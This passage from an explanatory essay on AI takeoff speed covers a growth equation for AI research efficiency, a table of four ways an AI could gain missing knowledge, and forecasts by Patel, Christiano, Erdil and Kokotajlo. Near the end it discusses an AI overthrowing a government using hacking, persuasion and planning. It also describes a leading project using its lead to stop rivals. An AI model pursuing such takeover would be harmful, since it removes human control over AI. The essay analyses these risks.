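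The equation behind many of these models shows where that knowledge could matter:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is how fast AI efficiency, A, is growing. L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work. The number β is above 0 because good ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the work on a fixed amount of hardware, C, then L = C × A, and the right side becomes proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1.

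If AI research depends on thousands of separate details, as Hanson expected, and the useful ones run out quickly, β is large and growth slows. If a few general ideas keep leading to new ones, β is small. But the knowledge needed for surgery or chip design may not affect β, since an AI can get better at AI research without it.

The equation also has no separate term for data for other fields. Forethought counts better data as a software improvement, which is reasonable when researchers get it by filtering web pages or generating exercises, but less so when it can come only from a hospital. Chan and colleagues likewise think a lack of data might hold back biology more than AI research.

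Patel thinks that narrow progress in AI research would still lead to better AI in general. He points out that machine-learning researchers, not experts in other fields, have made most of the improvements to training data. Learning methods also tend to work beyond the tasks they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, but it also works well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on simple programming and school mathematics, and these models are now useful for many other tasks.

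Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat on. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggested testing whether an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. That might be too hard for any intelligence, because Einstein relied on two centuries of later measurements and mathematics. But the video game test is a good one, because it measures how well an AI learns rather than what it already knows.

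Patel has a good case that automated AI research would raise s in the bottleneck formula in many fields at once. Reed's argument that most fields require practice in the real world is about p. A better learning method changes p less directly, but it still has some effect because a better learner needs fewer rounds of practice.

### Four ways to get the missing knowledge

The likely speed of takeoff therefore depends on where the missing knowledge has to come from, and so does the chance of a *local* takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead of all the others. The speeds below are rough guesses for an AI that is already as good as the best human researchers at working with computers.

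| How the AI can get the knowledge | Examples | Likely speed | Could one project pull ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By thinking | Mathematics, Go, much of programming | Days to months, depending on computing power | Yes, if it has better methods or more computing power and keeps its results secret |
| From records that anyone can read | Published medicine, law, engineering standards | Hours to weeks | Not by this alone, because rivals can read the same records |
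| Only by experiment | New medicines, new materials, long-term results of surgery | Months to decades, depending on the slowest tests | Gradually, if it owns more laboratories or chooses better experiments |
| From many private holders | Factory know-how, hospital records, customer data | Months to years, depending on negotiations and how quickly businesses adopt AI | Only if it gets exclusive access or takes over the businesses |

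Most professions fall into several rows. Surgery falls into all four, so an AI might reach the level of an average surgeon quickly and then improve slowly.

Fast learning may not lead to a local takeoff, because if all the knowledge is in public records, every project with a good enough learner can have it. Progress may also stay with one project when learning is slow. A rival that knows the method can repeat a calculation in an afternoon, but it may need five years to repeat a secret experiment that took a company five years. The secret is often hard to keep once the company sells something. When a new drug reaches pharmacies, everyone learns that it works without paying for the trial, although they may not learn how to make it.

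Private knowledge favours shared progress most strongly. A hospital can sell the same recordings to five AI companies, and usually earns more that way than by selling to one. Reed expects AI companies either to depend on the owners of this knowledge or to take over whole lines of business, one after another. Taking over businesses could eventually give a single company a great deal of power, but buying and running hospitals takes far longer than copying files.

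A head start matters more when AI software improves faster. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lead would make the leader's software 26% more efficient than its rival's if efficiency doubled every year, but 16 times as efficient if it doubled every month. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap in this way and make it more likely that the winner takes all.

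The lead in *time* would still be four months. A rival that kept working could reach the leader's present position four months later, unless the leader used that time to stop it. In cyberwarfare, where an attacker can do almost everything on a computer, four months might be enough. In a field where each useful experiment takes two years, a company could finish little in four months, however intelligent its AI was. Slow experiments therefore make a short lead less decisive, even if they don't slow AI research itself.

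The distribution of computing power also makes it unlikely that the leader would be small. In a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. A lead by either would be local because one project would be far ahead, but that project would have an appreciable share of the world's AI hardware, unlike the small team in Hanson's typical local explosion.

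### What forecasters expect

Dwarkesh Patel recently changed his mind about how fast AI will advance. In June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he described continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as a huge bottleneck. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027.

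AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, even though AI had shown little sign of being able to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so they value a good new theory more than a long list of solved problems. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better, so it can benefit enormously from a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas. He gives the transformer as an example, and describes an AI researcher's argument that it could have been invented two years earlier.

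Patel's forecast puts AI research largely in the first row of the table. That seems fair for improvements that a company can test with little compute, but less so for those that need months on a large data centre. His forecast for every other field also assumes that better general learning will let an AI acquire the knowledge in the rows about experiments and private knowledge by 2030. He admits that current models are worse than people at almost everything and can't even do his video editor's job. But he thinks automated research could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

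Four years is enough time for an AI to read everything, bargain for a lot of private data and run many short experiments, but not to finish many clinical trials that follow patients for five years. So his forecast is more plausible if the AI only has to match today's experts than if it also has to make discoveries that would take people decades of new trials.

Christiano expects even faster progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. An AI wouldn't need to master every field to overthrow a government. If it needed only skills such as hacking, persuasion and planning, slow progress in other fields would not delay it much. Forecasts for dangerous AI can therefore be much earlier than forecasts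 for AI that is better than people at everything.

On 27 November Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In his introduction, Patel says they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thinks the chance is around 20% (10–20% in the debate itself), and Kokotajlo thinks it is above 50%.

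Erdil traces the disagreement to the software feedback loop, which he describes as AI making ever better use of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, until something like ten years of progress takes six months. He doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the existing evidence is too weak to consider it likely. In Forethought's terms, he doubts that r will stay high enough for long enough when neither hardware nor real data is growing much. His median date for full automation is 2040.

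Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, and weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear fairly quickly. If he is right about data, an AI would need fewer experiments and fewer private records to learn each field. That would raise p as well as s, but the AI would still have to wait for the experiments it ran.

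Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. Patel reports that both consider the situation serious enough to need a real plan, because a 20% chance of superintelligence within about two years is already very high. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
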